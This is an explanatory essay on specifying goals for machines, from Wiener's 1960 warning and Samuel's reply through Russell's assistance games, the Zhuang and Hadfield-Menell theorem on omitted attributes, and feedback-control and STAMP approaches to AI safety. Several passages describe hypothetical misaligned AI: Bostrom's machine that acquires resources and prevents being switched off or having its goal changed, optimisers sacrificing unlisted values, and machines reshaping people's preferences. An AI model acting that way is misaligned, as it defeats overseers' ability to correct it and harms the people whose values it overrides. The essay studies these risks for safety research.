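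Nuclear war meets the whole condition, and Wiener thought learning machines might well be used to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The machines would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity first. He warned that if the rules for winning the game differ from what a country actually wants, the machine may win "on points" in a way that destroys the country.

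In a section called "Time Scales", Wiener made the argument more general. He held that trouble arises whenever two controllers work at very different speeds, whichever is faster. For example, a scientist takes part in the development of science, where fifty years are like a day in a person's life. She may believe that her work serves human ends, but she can check this only in part, because many of its effects will come after her death. Here the person is the faster partner, but she still lacks the information she needs to correct her course.

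### The bottle factory

Wiener gave a more ordinary example between the story of the sorcerer's apprentice and his warning about the purpose put into the machine. Someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and the unsold stock bankrupts the owner before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener gave no figures, but a few invented ones show how the harm builds up. Suppose the factory makes 1,000 bottles a day and sells 600. If the owner first looks into the warehouse after 182 days, he finds 72,800 unsold bottles. If he looks after 7 days, he finds 2,800. The order was equally wrong in both cases. As a formula,

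unsold bottles = (bottles made per day − bottles sold per day) × days until correction

The difference in brackets is the error in the order, and the number of days is the delay in correcting it. Because the formula multiplies them, the owner can reduce the harm by reducing either one. Suppose he can afford to hold 20,000 unsold bottles. At 400 extra bottles a day, he would reach that limit on day 50, so a monthly visit to the warehouse would let him correct the order in time. If he had ordered 650 bottles a day, only 50 a day would pile up, and a visit every six months would be enough because he would have 9,100 unsold bottles after 182 days.

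The bottles pile up in the factory for months, and the owner could walk in at any time. He could easily act but does not know that he should, which is the problem Wiener compared to ataxia. The example therefore illustrates that problem well, but it is a poor illustration of a machine that acts too fast for people to react.

The owner in this example can also recover from the mistake by melting down the bottles or selling them later. The formula does not apply to a machine whose first mistake is final. If a system launches missiles on the first day, it doesn't matter whether someone planned to inspect it after a week or six months. Only a correct order, or a person who has to approve the launch, can help.

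Now suppose the owner gets the order exactly right. The factory sells 600 bottles a day and makes 600. Then a competitor brings out a cheaper bottle, and sales fall to 300. The surplus of 300 a day grows to 2,100 bottles after a week and 54,600 after 182 days. It reaches the owner's limit of 20,000 on day 67, even though he was right to be sure of his order when he gave it. A correct order removes the error on the first day but does not protect him from later changes, so he still has to visit the warehouse.

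He could tell the factory to make each day as many bottles as it sold the day before. This order would cope with the fall in demand, but only if sales figures reach the factory every day. He has therefore improved the order by adding a feedback connection. He would still have to revise the order if, for example, customers began to return used bottles for a refund.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He denied that a machine is a genie or has a will, according to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. Apart from an occasional malfunction, he wrote, only what someone has put into a machine comes out of it. Its apparent intentions "are the intentions of the human programmer, as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions that it derives from these by the programmer's rules. A version of the passage in Freethink's *AI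 doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* names Wiener.

This answers the talk of defiance well. A checkers program that beats the man who wrote it is doing what he built it to do. Wiener had argued in the same paper that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and had pointed to clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters. The comparison with slavery is probably the weakest part of his case, because the slaves had wishes of their own and nothing suggested that Samuel's program acquired any by learning to play better.

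Samuel's reply is much weaker against the bottle factory example. The owner presumably wanted a profit, but he specified maximum production and got it. Samuel's phrase "as specified in advance" covers only what people have written into the program, whereas Wiener was worried about the difference between that and what they want. Subsidiary intentions make the difference more dangerous. A war machine that sacrifices its own country to gain points has derived that step from the rules of the game, as Samuel described, without malfunctioning.

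The reply also doesn't account for time. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener accepted that "in one sense" a designer builds a machine's unexpected intelligence into it. But he argued that if Samuel had foreseen everything the program would do, Samuel should have had no difficulty beating it. This doesn't quite follow, because a player can know all of an opponent's rules and still lose by calculating more slowly. But a supervisor who calculates too slowly has a similar problem, since knowing the rules is of little use if he cannot work out their consequences before the machine has acted.

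Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In 1981 he wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that the fears had proved largely unjustified. In a draft of those comments, he complained that people who followed Wiener's view were blaming the computer for human failings. But Wiener blamed people too. In a 1964 interview, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said that if people turned out to be less intelligent than their machines, the result would be suicide and not assassination. Both men thought the mistakes come from human beings, but they disagreed about how much damage such a mistake can do once a machine carries it out. Samuel's point about where intentions come from does not settle this disagreement.

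### Feedback that "goes through us"

*God and Golem, Inc.* contains Wiener's fullest account of how people should deal with machines that follow instructions literally. It retells "The Monkey's Paw" and explains why such mistakes are usually less serious in everyday life. People generally pursue a wish in stages and compare each result with what they expected, so "the feedback goes through us" and they can turn back. The danger grows if the feedback is inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has reached the final goal. Wiener said he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric feedback unless it had a handle with which he could take over. Even an excellent servomechanism would not replace the handle, which belongs to a separate feedback loop that runs through the passenger.

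The designer of a goal-seeking machine has to foresee every step of its task, whereas someone who does the task by hand can look a few steps ahead and deal with new difficulties as they come up. Wiener thought that fail-safe devices have very little value against a danger nobody has recognised. A pump that breaks down by emptying itself is safer than one that explodes, but its designer has to know that pumps can explode.

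For this reason he argued that engineers must get used to formulating human purposes. A partial and inadequate idea of what people want had done little harm in the past because their machines could not do very much. This is close to the goal-specification framing, but Wiener did not expect anyone to write the purpose down once and for all. For example, he didn't think linguists could give a machine complete rules for a good translation. One possible test is to have one machine translate an English text into Danish and another translate it back, and see whether an English speaker recognises the result as equivalent. Wiener considered this test necessary but not sufficient. He preferred to let the machine offer several versions of a sentence and have an expert choose among them. He applied the same idea to medicine, where a machine might help a doctor find the relevant signs but need not complete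 the diagnosis. He warned that a medical machine with a closed, permanent policy would sooner or later cause many deaths.

He also saw that sound purposes go out of date, as the order for 600 bottles did. When many infants died and medicine could do little, it made sense to urge people to have many children. Better medicine had changed that, in his view, and by 1964 he regarded overpopulation as the most serious danger to humanity. He concluded that a society must in time "reconsider our old optimization", and he criticised both Marxists and believers in free enterprise for treating ideas from an earlier industrial age as permanent. His forecast about population is open to dispute, but his argument requires only that circumstances change after people have chosen a goal.

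### How later writers quote the sentence

Later writers have drawn on different parts of Wiener's argument. A LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, quotes the war game and the sorcerer's apprentice because they resemble current discussions of AI risk. *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), which deals with AI in education, uses the argument about time. It describes machines getting faster while human abilities stay much the same, so that people find it harder to keep up.

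Readers often encounter Wiener's best-known sentence through Stuart Russell, whose versions differ from the text in *Science*. They replace the clause about speed and missing data with an ellipsis, and they read "interfere effectively" where *Science* printed "efficiently interfere", though the meaning is much the same. The different wording may come from another printing, since Wiener published related material in more than one place. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes a very similar passage about slaves from his contribution to *Dimensions of Mind*, a volume of conference proceedings also from 1960.

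The ellipsis matters more because it removes the explanation of why people cannot interfere with the machine, and that explanation points to remedies. If the action is too fast, a designer may be able to slow it down or require approval before any irreversible step. If the overseer lacks data, someone can supply it. The shortened sentence still applies only to machines with which people cannot interfere, but without the clause a reader may take that inability as a fixed fact about the machine, and the only remaining advice is to get the purpose right.

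Wiener himself shortened the warning in his interview with U.S. News & World Report. He advised anyone who programs a computer for war to be sure that its criterion for winning is what they really want, not "a formalization of what you want". He didn't mention speed or missing data, but he was talking about when to push the nuclear button, a decision nobody can correct after the missiles have landed.

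## The case for specifying the right goal

By 1964, Wiener thought engineers would have to get used to formulating human purposes. The researchers who did the most to give machines explicit goals worked in artificial intelligence, and John McCarthy, who named that field, was trying to keep his distance from Wiener.

### How AI separated from cybernetics

In the summer of 1956, a group of mathematicians, psychologists, engineers and programmers met at Dartmouth College to define a new field. Melanie Mitchell recounts in *Symbols versus Cybernetics* that they hoped to make machines that use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. John McCarthy, who organised the meeting, had called their subject "artificial intelligence". In *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield*, McCarthy (1989) explained that he invented the term partly to escape association with cybernetics,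 whose "concentration on analog feedback seemed misguided", and that he wanted neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to have to argue with him.

McCarthy was writing more than thirty years later, and the remark about gurus suggests that personal feeling played a part. But his technical reason fits what the group went on to do. In an analog device such as Ashby's homeostat, a physical quantity such as an electric current represents the error, and Ashby had to build the goal into the angle at which a relay closed. A programmer can write the goal down as a description. McCarthy recalled that the Dartmouth meeting was the first to publicly emphasize programming computers instead of building special machines, and that neither Wiener nor Ashby thought in those terms.

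Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* quotes the conjecture behind the conference that researchers could in principle describe learning and every other part of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate them. The conjecture does not cover whether anyone can describe equally precisely what an intelligent machine should do for people.

Two of the participants, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, soon had a program that worked from an explicit goal. Their *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) described the General Problem Solver, or GPS. A user gives GPS a present state, a goal state and a set of permitted operations. The program compares the two states, picks a difference and looks for an operation that reduces it. If it cannot apply that operation yet, it sets a subgoal of changing the state until it can.

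Suppose the task is to turn the logical formula "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". R is on the wrong side, so the program swaps the two halves. The first half now contains "implies" where the goal has "or", so the program uses a rule of logic to rewrite that half as "P or Q". It then swaps P and Q, which removes the last difference.

GPS works much like negative feedback, but a thermostat measures the room again after each correction, while GPS compares descriptions it has rewritten itself. It could not detect a description that was wrong about the world. That doesn't matter in logic, where the goal formula also contains everything anyone wants from the answer, but few tasks outside logic have such complete goals.

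Work in this style, known as symbolic AI, displaced cybernetics. The Open University's *Conclusion* to a course unit on the two fields suggests several reasons. Cyberneticists mainly wanted to understand intelligence, whereas AI researchers promised working systems soon. The computers of the time may have been too weak for cybernetic designs. The two groups also competed for money and may have disliked each other.

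In a passage reproduced in *On AI vs/as cybernetics*, the computer scientist Michael Jordan argues that Wiener's agenda has come to dominate under McCarthy's name. He associates Wiener with statistics, pattern recognition and control theory, and McCarthy with logic. Even if Jordan is right about the methods, people still have to specify an explicit goal, because someone who trains a network on data must choose which number the training should increase or reduce.

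### The standard model

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) places this habit in a much older tradition, beginning with Aristotle's remark that people "deliberate not about ends, but about means". He follows the idea to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in the twentieth century that anyone with sufficiently consistent preferences acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility function. Consistency includes preferring A to C if one prefers A to B and B to C. AI researchers applied this account of rational action to machines, but with people supplying the machine's preferences.

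A route planner, for example, receives a destination and a cost for each road, and finds the cheapest way to get there. A reinforcement learning system receives a reward r at each step and a discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, and learns to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor is part of the objective, although it looks like a technical detail. Suppose such a system runs Wiener's bottle factory in daily steps, with γ = 0.9. A bankruptcy 182 days ahead then counts for about five billionths of what it would count today. The system would behave almost as if the objective did not include bankruptcy, even though it does.

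Russell includes control theorists among the people who work this way, along with statisticians, economists and operations researchers. On his account, researchers in cybernetics and AI agreed that a machine's objective comes from outside the machine, but differed over how the machine should reach it.

Russell now calls the standard model a mistake. It works for Go because the rules state exactly what counts as winning. Outside such artificial settings, he sees very little chance that people can specify a machine's objectives completely and correctly. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would at some stage take control. Russell thinks this could happen without any machine becoming conscious or inventing its own goals. It would be enough for a highly competent machine to pursue a fixed objective that people had specified imperfectly.

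### From an omission to an extreme outcome

An imperfect objective is dangerous partly because people can't list everything they value. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares AI designers with people who draw up contracts. Both have to put what they intend into a form that can guide another party's behaviour, and both lose part of it. People fill many of the gaps themselves. For example, a builder will usually avoid walling in a neighbour's cat even if the contract doesn't mention it. A machine that only maximises its stated reward has no incentive to avoid harms that the reward leaves out.

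Leaving something out of an objective is harmless by itself. A chess program's objective leaves out the weather, for example, and this does the weather no harm. The omission becomes a problem when the omitted thing competes with something in the objective for the same land, money or attention. An optimiser can then raise its score by giving up some of the omitted thing, and it will keep doing so for as long as the score rises.

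The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the risk of giving a machine the wrong goal in 2003, with a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips and that eventually converts the Earth into clips and clip factories. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that a capable machine, even one with no hostility towards people, would find some intermediate steps useful for almost any final goal. For instance, it would have reason to acquire resources, because it could usually do more with them, and to stop anyone from switching it off or changing its goal, because it could not then achieve the original one.

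Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on alignment, argued in the essay *Value Is Fragile* (2009) that an objective can be nearly right and still lead to a worthless future. If the objective included everything people value except their dislike of boredom, an optimiser might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever. In his view, the size of an error in the objective does not reliably indicate the size of the loss.

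These are thought experiments about machines of enormous power, so they cannot show how likely such outcomes are. Some evidence supports the narrower claim that greater capability makes a faulty objective more harmful. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a finding by Alexander Pan and colleagues (2022) that more capable agents often achieve "higher proxy reward and lower true reward" than less capable ones. The proxy is the objective function that the system receives in place of what people want. The pattern did not hold in every case, and the agents dated from 2022, but the finding is consistent with what Bostrom and Yudkowsky would expect.

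Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, focused on the machine's aim rather than the written objective. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he called an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. By this definition, an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its user likes them is aligned, even if the user wanted oranges. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call an AI misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. Their definition seems to count the apples as a failure of alignment. Christiano's usefully separates an assistant that would accept correction from one that wouldn't. But it assumes that a machine is trying to do something identifiable, and a trained system may have learned a goal its designers did not intend.

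### A theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, formalized the argument about omissions. They describe the world by L attributes, and people's utility U rises with each of them. The attributes share limited resources, so raising one leaves less for the others. Each attribute also has a minimum value. A robot receives a fixed proxy for U that depends on only some of the attributes, and it increases that proxy as far as the resources allow.

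Two attributes are enough to show what happens. Suppose a town puts a robot in charge of a factory and the river beside it. Let x be the factory's output and y the cleanliness of the river, on scales that can go below zero. The town's utility and the limit on resources are

U = 10 − 2^(−x) − 2^(−y), with x + y ≤ 4

More output and a cleaner river are always better, but each extra unit of either matters half as much as the one before. The town tells the robot to maximise output and forgets to mention the river. The robot starts with output x = 0 and cleanliness y = 4, and each unit of output it produces lowers cleanliness by one unit.

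| Output x | River y | Utility U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 9.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 8.94 |
| 6 | −2 | 5.98 |
| 10 | −6 | −54.0 |

At first the robot helps the town, because the river was very clean and the factory was idle. The town is best off at x = 2. By x = 4 it is no better off than at the start, and after that its losses grow quickly. A weak robot that could only reach x = 2 would look perfectly aligned.

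Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from its goal is at its lowest possible value. If the river could still get dirtier, the robot could pollute it slightly more and use the resources this freed to raise output, so it would not yet have settled.

Their main theorem is that an incomplete objective can lead to "arbitrarily low" utility. In the example, the highest output compatible with a utility of at least zero is about 7.3, which leaves the river at about −3.3. If the river's floor is lower than that, the robot can raise output further, and any higher output means a utility below zero. The same reasoning works for any other level of utility, provided the floor is low enough.

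The proof also needs a condition on people's preferences and the limits on resources. For any chosen level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. This holds, for example, when each attribute matters less as it increases, as in the town. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that without such a condition, a robot can pursue at least one incomplete proxy without a guaranteed loss.

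In practice, the size of the loss depends a good deal on how low the neglected attributes can fall. If the river could not get worse than y = 0, the robot would stop there and the town would be as well off as at the start. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, a system recommends content, and utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, so the best total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the designers ask only for the sum of revenue and engagement, the system raises those two to about 7.1 each and the others fall to zero. Total utility is then about 14.1, which is a serious but limited loss.

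The assumption that everything competes for the same resources is also strong. It implies that the robot can sacrifice any attribute omitted from its goal to get more of those included, whereas a real factory could increase its output for years without affecting, say, the quality of the local school. The theorem therefore supports the argument better when the machine is powerful and has a wide range of action than when it has a narrow job.

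Designers could avoid the loss by forbidding the robot to change anything the objective leaves out. If the river has to stay at y = 2, any increase in output is a gain for the town. But the designers would have to protect attributes they have not thought of. They could also limit how hard the machine optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work, among others, for this approach. However, to stop the robot at x = 2, someone has to know that this is the right place to stop.

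### Russell's remedy

Russell proposes machines that have to pursue people's objectives but are uncertain what these are, rather than machines with a fixed objective. They would infer people's objectives from human behaviour, including choices, commands, permissions and failures to act.

He formalises this as an assistance game. In the simplest version, a person and a robot both try to maximise the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each reward function the person might have, and revises these probabilities as they interact.

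Suppose a heating system assigns a probability of 30% to the resident preferring 18 °C and 70% to the resident preferring 20 °C. If it minimises the expected squared error and can learn nothing more, its best choice is 0.3 × 18 + 0.7 × 20 = 19.4 °C. It then behaves exactly like a thermostat set to 19.4 °C. Russell makes the general point that unresolvable uncertainty about the objective is equivalent to a fixed, average objective.

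Now the resident turns the dial down. Suppose that someone who prefers 18 would do this 90% of the time, and that someone who prefers 20 would do it 10% of the time, perhaps by accident. The probability that the resident prefers 18 becomes

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79

and the best temperature falls to about 18.4 °C. What makes the difference is the turn of the dial. Russell himself says that the flow of information about preferences at "run-time", while the machine is working, is the main difference between his model and the standard one. This is a feedback channel. The machine acts, the person responds, and the machine corrects its estimate of what the person wants. An ordinary thermostat corrects only the temperature, whereas this one corrects its target too.

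Such a robot will let people switch it off. It will also tend to leave things alone if it does not know how much people value them, so a robot unsure of the river's value would tend not to pollute it. Russell adds that, under certain assumptions, people are at least as well off with the robot as without it.

One of the assumptions is about the robot's initial probabilities. The heating system above gives 16 °C zero probability. If the resident wants 16 °C, turning the dial will never take the system below 18 °C, because zero multiplied by any evidence is still zero. A designer who forgets to include a preference among the possibilities makes much the same mistake as one who leaves it out of an objective, though the designer of an uncertain machine can at least include possibilities without deciding between them.

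Inferring preferences from behaviour is also hard. Russell gives the example of a chess player who loses through a bad move. A machine that treated the player as perfectly rational would infer that the player wanted to lose. People's preferences also change, and a machine might gradually mould them until they are easier to satisfy. This resembles the nitroglycerin worker holding the thermometer under the cold tap, except that the machine would be changing a person instead of a thermometer, and that person may sincerely report being content.

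### The objection that people test and revise

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker calls scenarios like the paper-clip machine "self-refuting". He argues that they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The machine, too, must be able to rewire brains yet unable to work out what a simple request means. Pinker says that balancing conflicting goals and interpreting a speaker's intentions are part of intelligence.

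Pinker's point about understanding is less persuasive than it sounds, partly because he writes earlier in the same essay, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." A machine could understand that the town cares about its river and still have an objective that includes only output, so it would have no conflict to balance. Pinker's reply would work if the machine's objective were to do what the town meant, but the disagreement is about how to give it that objective.

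The point about testing is stronger. Pinker notes that engineers develop technology gradually, test it before use and keep adjusting it. In his account, feedback from accident statistics helped cut deaths in industry, transport and the home by more than 95% from their highest levels in the early twentieth century. He takes this as an example of the social feedback Wiener valued, and asks why AI should be different.

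Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also start from the fact that designers constantly revise objectives, and work out when this is enough. In their extended model, a person looks at the world at regular intervals and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. With no further assumptions, the only safe policy is to switch it off at once, because the robot might ruin the river for a tiny gain in output. They therefore assume that the robot never wastes resources, and prove that the person can keep making things better by rewarding whatever matters most at the time, as long as the robot does not change the world much between inspections.

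In the town, this means rewarding output until x = 2 and then stopping. Suppose output rises by 0.1 units a day. A council that inspects the river weekly might let output overshoot by as much as 0.7 units, which leaves utility at 9.44, close to the best possible. With an inspection every 30 days, the overshoot might be 3 units, and utility would fall to 7.97, lower than at the start. If the robot works ten times as fast, even weekly inspections might allow an overshoot of 7 units, and utility would be about −22, although the objective is no more incomplete than in the other two cases.

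Pinker's objection is therefore right for a machine that works slowly enough for people to notice the harm and revise its objective, as much ordinary technology does. His accident figures come from failures that were bad enough to be recorded but small enough to learn from, so they are less reassuring about a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible. A trial run has a similar weakness. If the council had tested its robot only as far as x = 2, every result would have been encouraging.

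Pinker argues that an intelligent system has to learn about the world by engaging with it, one domain at a time, at a pace set by physical events. If so, people should have time to respond. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine would become all-powerful overnight, but the town's robot did not need to, because nobody looked at the river for a week.

Revision also depends on the machine allowing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say the robot must not hinder people's attempts to change its proxy, but Russell expects a capable machine with a fixed objective to act in advance to make sure it achieves that objective. Even if the machine cooperates, people may not want to inspect it as often as safety requires. *Governing AI Agents* makes this point about human agents, saying that a principal who controls them very closely loses much of the benefit of delegating.

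## The case for returning to feedback control

Pinker pointed to testing and revision as reasons not to worry much about badly chosen objectives. Some researchers who do worry about them also want continual revision, because they doubt that anyone can state a machine's goal once and for all.

### Driving without sensors

In 2019 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah made this case with the example of a car. In principle, someone could program a car with no sensors to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles if they could predict the weather, the grip of every stretch of road, the exact effect of each turn of the wheel and the movements of all the other cars. In practice, small errors add up. A car whose heading is one degree off drifts about 1.7 metres sideways in every 100 metres, so at motorway speed it would stray into the next lane within seconds. A car with a camera can correct the same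 error almost at once.

Control theorists can prove part of the case for feedback. For many motion tasks, they can design a feedback controller that gets the machine safely to its destination even if an adversary keeps pushing it off course, as long as the adversary's strength is limited. For any given plan that a machine follows without sensors, there is usually some push that would defeat it.

Shah compared the car without sensors to a machine that learns a complete utility function and then follows it forever. That function would have to cover technologies and situations nobody has thought of, and people's preferences will change as these arrive. In the comparison, these changes are the wind and traffic, and new information about what people want is the view from the camera. Shah held that any proposal for aligning AI needs some way to take in information about what people want in radically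 different circumstances, but he did not conclude that people must steer a machine every few steps.

This is an analogy, since the theorems concern machines that move towards a known destination. It is still a good argument against a fixed statement of values, but it does not require giving up goals. Russell's assistance game already meets Shah's requirement, because the robot keeps learning from the person it serves.

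### Three ways to fill in the loop

Anyone who applies feedback control to AI has to decide what corresponds to the thermostat, the room, the setting on the dial and the thermometer. Recent authors have made very different choices.

Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that alignment researchers should adopt optimal control theory, the mathematics of minimising a stated cost over time. The paper divides an AI system into ten layers, from the chips through training and outputs to the effects on society. For each layer, engineers would specify what they can measure and correct, and how a correction there affects the other layers. For example, if a model harms society, its developers might have to change the training data several layers down.

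*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is about agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses one action after another, such as editing a file or running a search. It derives six design principles from cybernetics, including one from Ashby's law of requisite variety. Chin and colleagues have the broadest scope. They define control as setting plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieving them, and they distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to achieve it. For example, a delivery company is an entity whose system includes trucks, routes and drivers, and the drivers have goals of their own. The company doesn't steer the trucks, but it can offer the drivers a bonus for reaching a delivery target.

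| Proposal | Controller | Controlled process | Reference value | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perrier's worked example | A rule that adjusts the model during training | The model's weights and outputs | A target score and target weights | A noisy score of the outputs |
| Wang and colleagues | The language model that chooses actions | The agent's working text and the files or websites it acts on | The task as the user first stated it | Results of tests, commands and searches |
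| Chin and colleagues | The decision-making part of an entity's system | The surroundings the entity wants to change | A goal the entity sets and can change | Instruments, people or both |

### What the three proposals establish

Only Perrier's proposal comes with a proof, and it covers a very simple model of training. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. With a single weight w, the model is

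w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise

where u is the correction at each step. Suppose the target weight is w\*, and each step costs (w − w\*)² for being off target plus R × u² for making the correction. A standard theorem then gives the best long-run rule, which is to remove a fixed fraction of the distance from w\* at every step. If R is 2, the best fraction is one half. If R is 12, large corrections are more expensive and the best fraction is a quarter.

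In Perrier's version, the controller has to infer many weights from one noisy score. Another textbook result, the separation principle, lets the designer first find the best estimate of the weights and then apply the same kind of rule to that estimate. The result assumes that the weights and the score respond linearly, that the noise follows a bell curve and that the penalties are quadratic. Perrier acknowledges the objection that large language models are far too complex for such mathematics, and replies that even approximate models can give useful safety bounds. That may be so, but the worked example does not provide such a bound for a real language model.

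As with the water tank, the best fraction is the same whatever the target w\* is. The correction rule Perrier prints leaves out w\*, so it would pull the weights towards zero. This is easy to fix by measuring the weights from w\* instead, but someone still has to supply w\*.

Wang and colleagues rely on analogy. Some of the laws they start from are theorems about regulators or communication channels, not about language models. Their most interesting comparison is between homeostasis and what they call goal drift. As an agent works, the text it works from fills up with error messages, partial results and abandoned plans, and the original instruction makes up less and less of what it responds to. They give the example of an agent that has to study the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models and, through a series of reasonable-looking steps, ends up reading about benchmarks for prompt-writing.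 They treat this as a failure to keep a vital quantity within its limits, like a body that cannot hold its temperature.

An agent's distance from its task is much harder to measure than a patient's temperature. For research agents, Wang and colleagues suggest scoring each new search by its similarity to the original question and flagging it if the score is too low. They also recommend that an agent look for analogies in other fields when its searches become repetitive. The similarity check could easily flag such a search as drift, even though the agent would be doing what it should.

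Wang and colleagues give more concrete advice on programming. The software around the agent should run the tests after every edit and, after a failure, block the next edit until the agent has written a diagnosis. It should also restate the original task every 20 to 50 steps. Wang and colleagues rightly call such recommendations falsifiable, but they do not test them. They cite the success of existing software that feeds results back to agents, which supports giving the agent its test results but is weaker evidence for the comparison between a task and a body temperature.

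Chin and colleagues offer a definition, which nobody can prove or test in the same way. It is useful mainly because it treats choosing and changing goals as part of control, while the equations for the thermostat leave them out. It also allows for vague goals, such as a mathematician's goal of proving a theorem without knowing which one. But what counts as "plausible" and "reliable" under the definition depends on the people who set the goal and on the circumstances. A company and its customers could therefore apply it to the same chatbot and disagree about whether the company is in control.

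### When the controller is an organisation

Engineers who study accidents have more practical experience with a similar idea. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson based an account of accidents, known as STAMP, on systems theory. *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016) quotes her view that accidents result from "inadequate control or enforcement of constraints on safety-related behavior" at each level of a system's development and operation. A constraint is a condition the system must not violate, and the controller that fails to enforce it may be a program, an operator, a company or a regulator.

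*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies this approach to AI. In Dobbe's account, a controller needs a goal (including the safety constraints), a way to affect the process, feedback about the state of the process, and a model of how the process behaves. Accidents often happen because the model is wrong.

Dobbe uses these conditions to analyse the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. A risk classification system played a part. Many of the families fell deeply into debt, and some had to sell their homes. In his analysis, the system used illegitimate inputs to inform decisions about families. It had no model of what a false accusation would do to a family and no safeguards against one. A more accurate classifier would have led to fewer false accusations, but the people still falsely accused would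 have needed a proper way to appeal.

The organisation also has to supervise the people it puts in the feedback loop. When one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, most journalists focused on the test driver, who had been looking at her phone. As Dobbe recounts, American crash investigators named the driver's behaviour as the probable cause but also blamed the company for overseeing its drivers ineffectively and failing to address their complacency.

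Safety constraints are appealing reference values because they do not require a complete account of what people want. A government does not need a theory of the good life to decide that no family should lose its home through a classification error. But somebody has to think of the constraint first. Dobbe quotes Leveson's finding that nearly all the serious software-related accidents of the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements, not coding errors. Often the software met its specification, but the specification was wrong or incomplete. This evidence comes from the control tradition, yet it supports the concern with specifying goals.

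Constraints are harder to write for general-purpose AI because people use it for so many things. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. He argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including the people and institutions around a model, so testing the model alone cannot establish it. His argument is persuasive for a benefits office, where an analyst can list the people and decisions involved, but it is not obvious where the same analysis would stop for a chatbot with millions of users.

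Analysts have begun to apply STAMP to AI. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) uses it to model governance as a hierarchy of controllers and feedback signals. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) notes the method's record of finding hazards in comparable fields but leaves open whether it will be as useful for AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) studies a very simple control arrangement and suggests that a related method of hazard analysis can identify ways of losing control of at least some systems that include AI.

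The same paper observes that a chief executive can control an organisation of thousands of people who are collectively far more capable than any one person. This is some reason to think that a weaker controller can direct a stronger system. But the comparison is limited, because employees are human beings who need their salaries and can go to prison. The paper accepts that controlling a superintelligent AI is a different challenge. If such an AI turned out to be uncontrollable, drawing a control structure for it might be of little use.

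### The missing setpoint and sensor

All these proposals rely on feedback control, which needs a reference value and a way to measure the distance from it. Neither is available for human values. Shah conceded that the reference value is missing. The driver in his example knows where Los Angeles is and only has to stay on the road, whereas people do not fully know what they want an AI system to achieve, so they cannot always give good feedback, even when the machine prompts them for it.

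One critic objects to applying control theory to AI alignment. Engineers use control theory when they know where a system should be but can move it only through a limited actuator, such as a rudder. In alignment, the critic argues, the setpoint is vague and nobody can reliably measure how close a model is to it. If engineers had a clear setpoint and a reliable measurement, they could adjust the model's weights until it reached the setpoint, and would not need control theory.

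The last step goes too far. Adjusting weights a little at a time in response to a measured error is itself a feedback process, and a driver who knows where Los Angeles is still needs to see the road. But the critic is right about where the main difficulty lies, and a small change to the rule for the water tank shows why. Suppose that there is no delay and that the gauge always reads b degrees too high. Then

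T(t+1) = T(t) − k [T(t) + b − r]

The temperature stops changing when the expression in brackets is zero, which happens at T = r − b. This result does not depend on the gain k, so better tuning will make the controller reach the wrong temperature sooner but cannot remove the error in the gauge.

Suppose a company wants its support chatbot to help 90% of customers, and counts everyone who does not write back as helped. If 20% of customers give up without writing back, the company's figure reaches 90% when the chatbot has helped only 70%. The company then stops improving the chatbot because it believes it has met its target.

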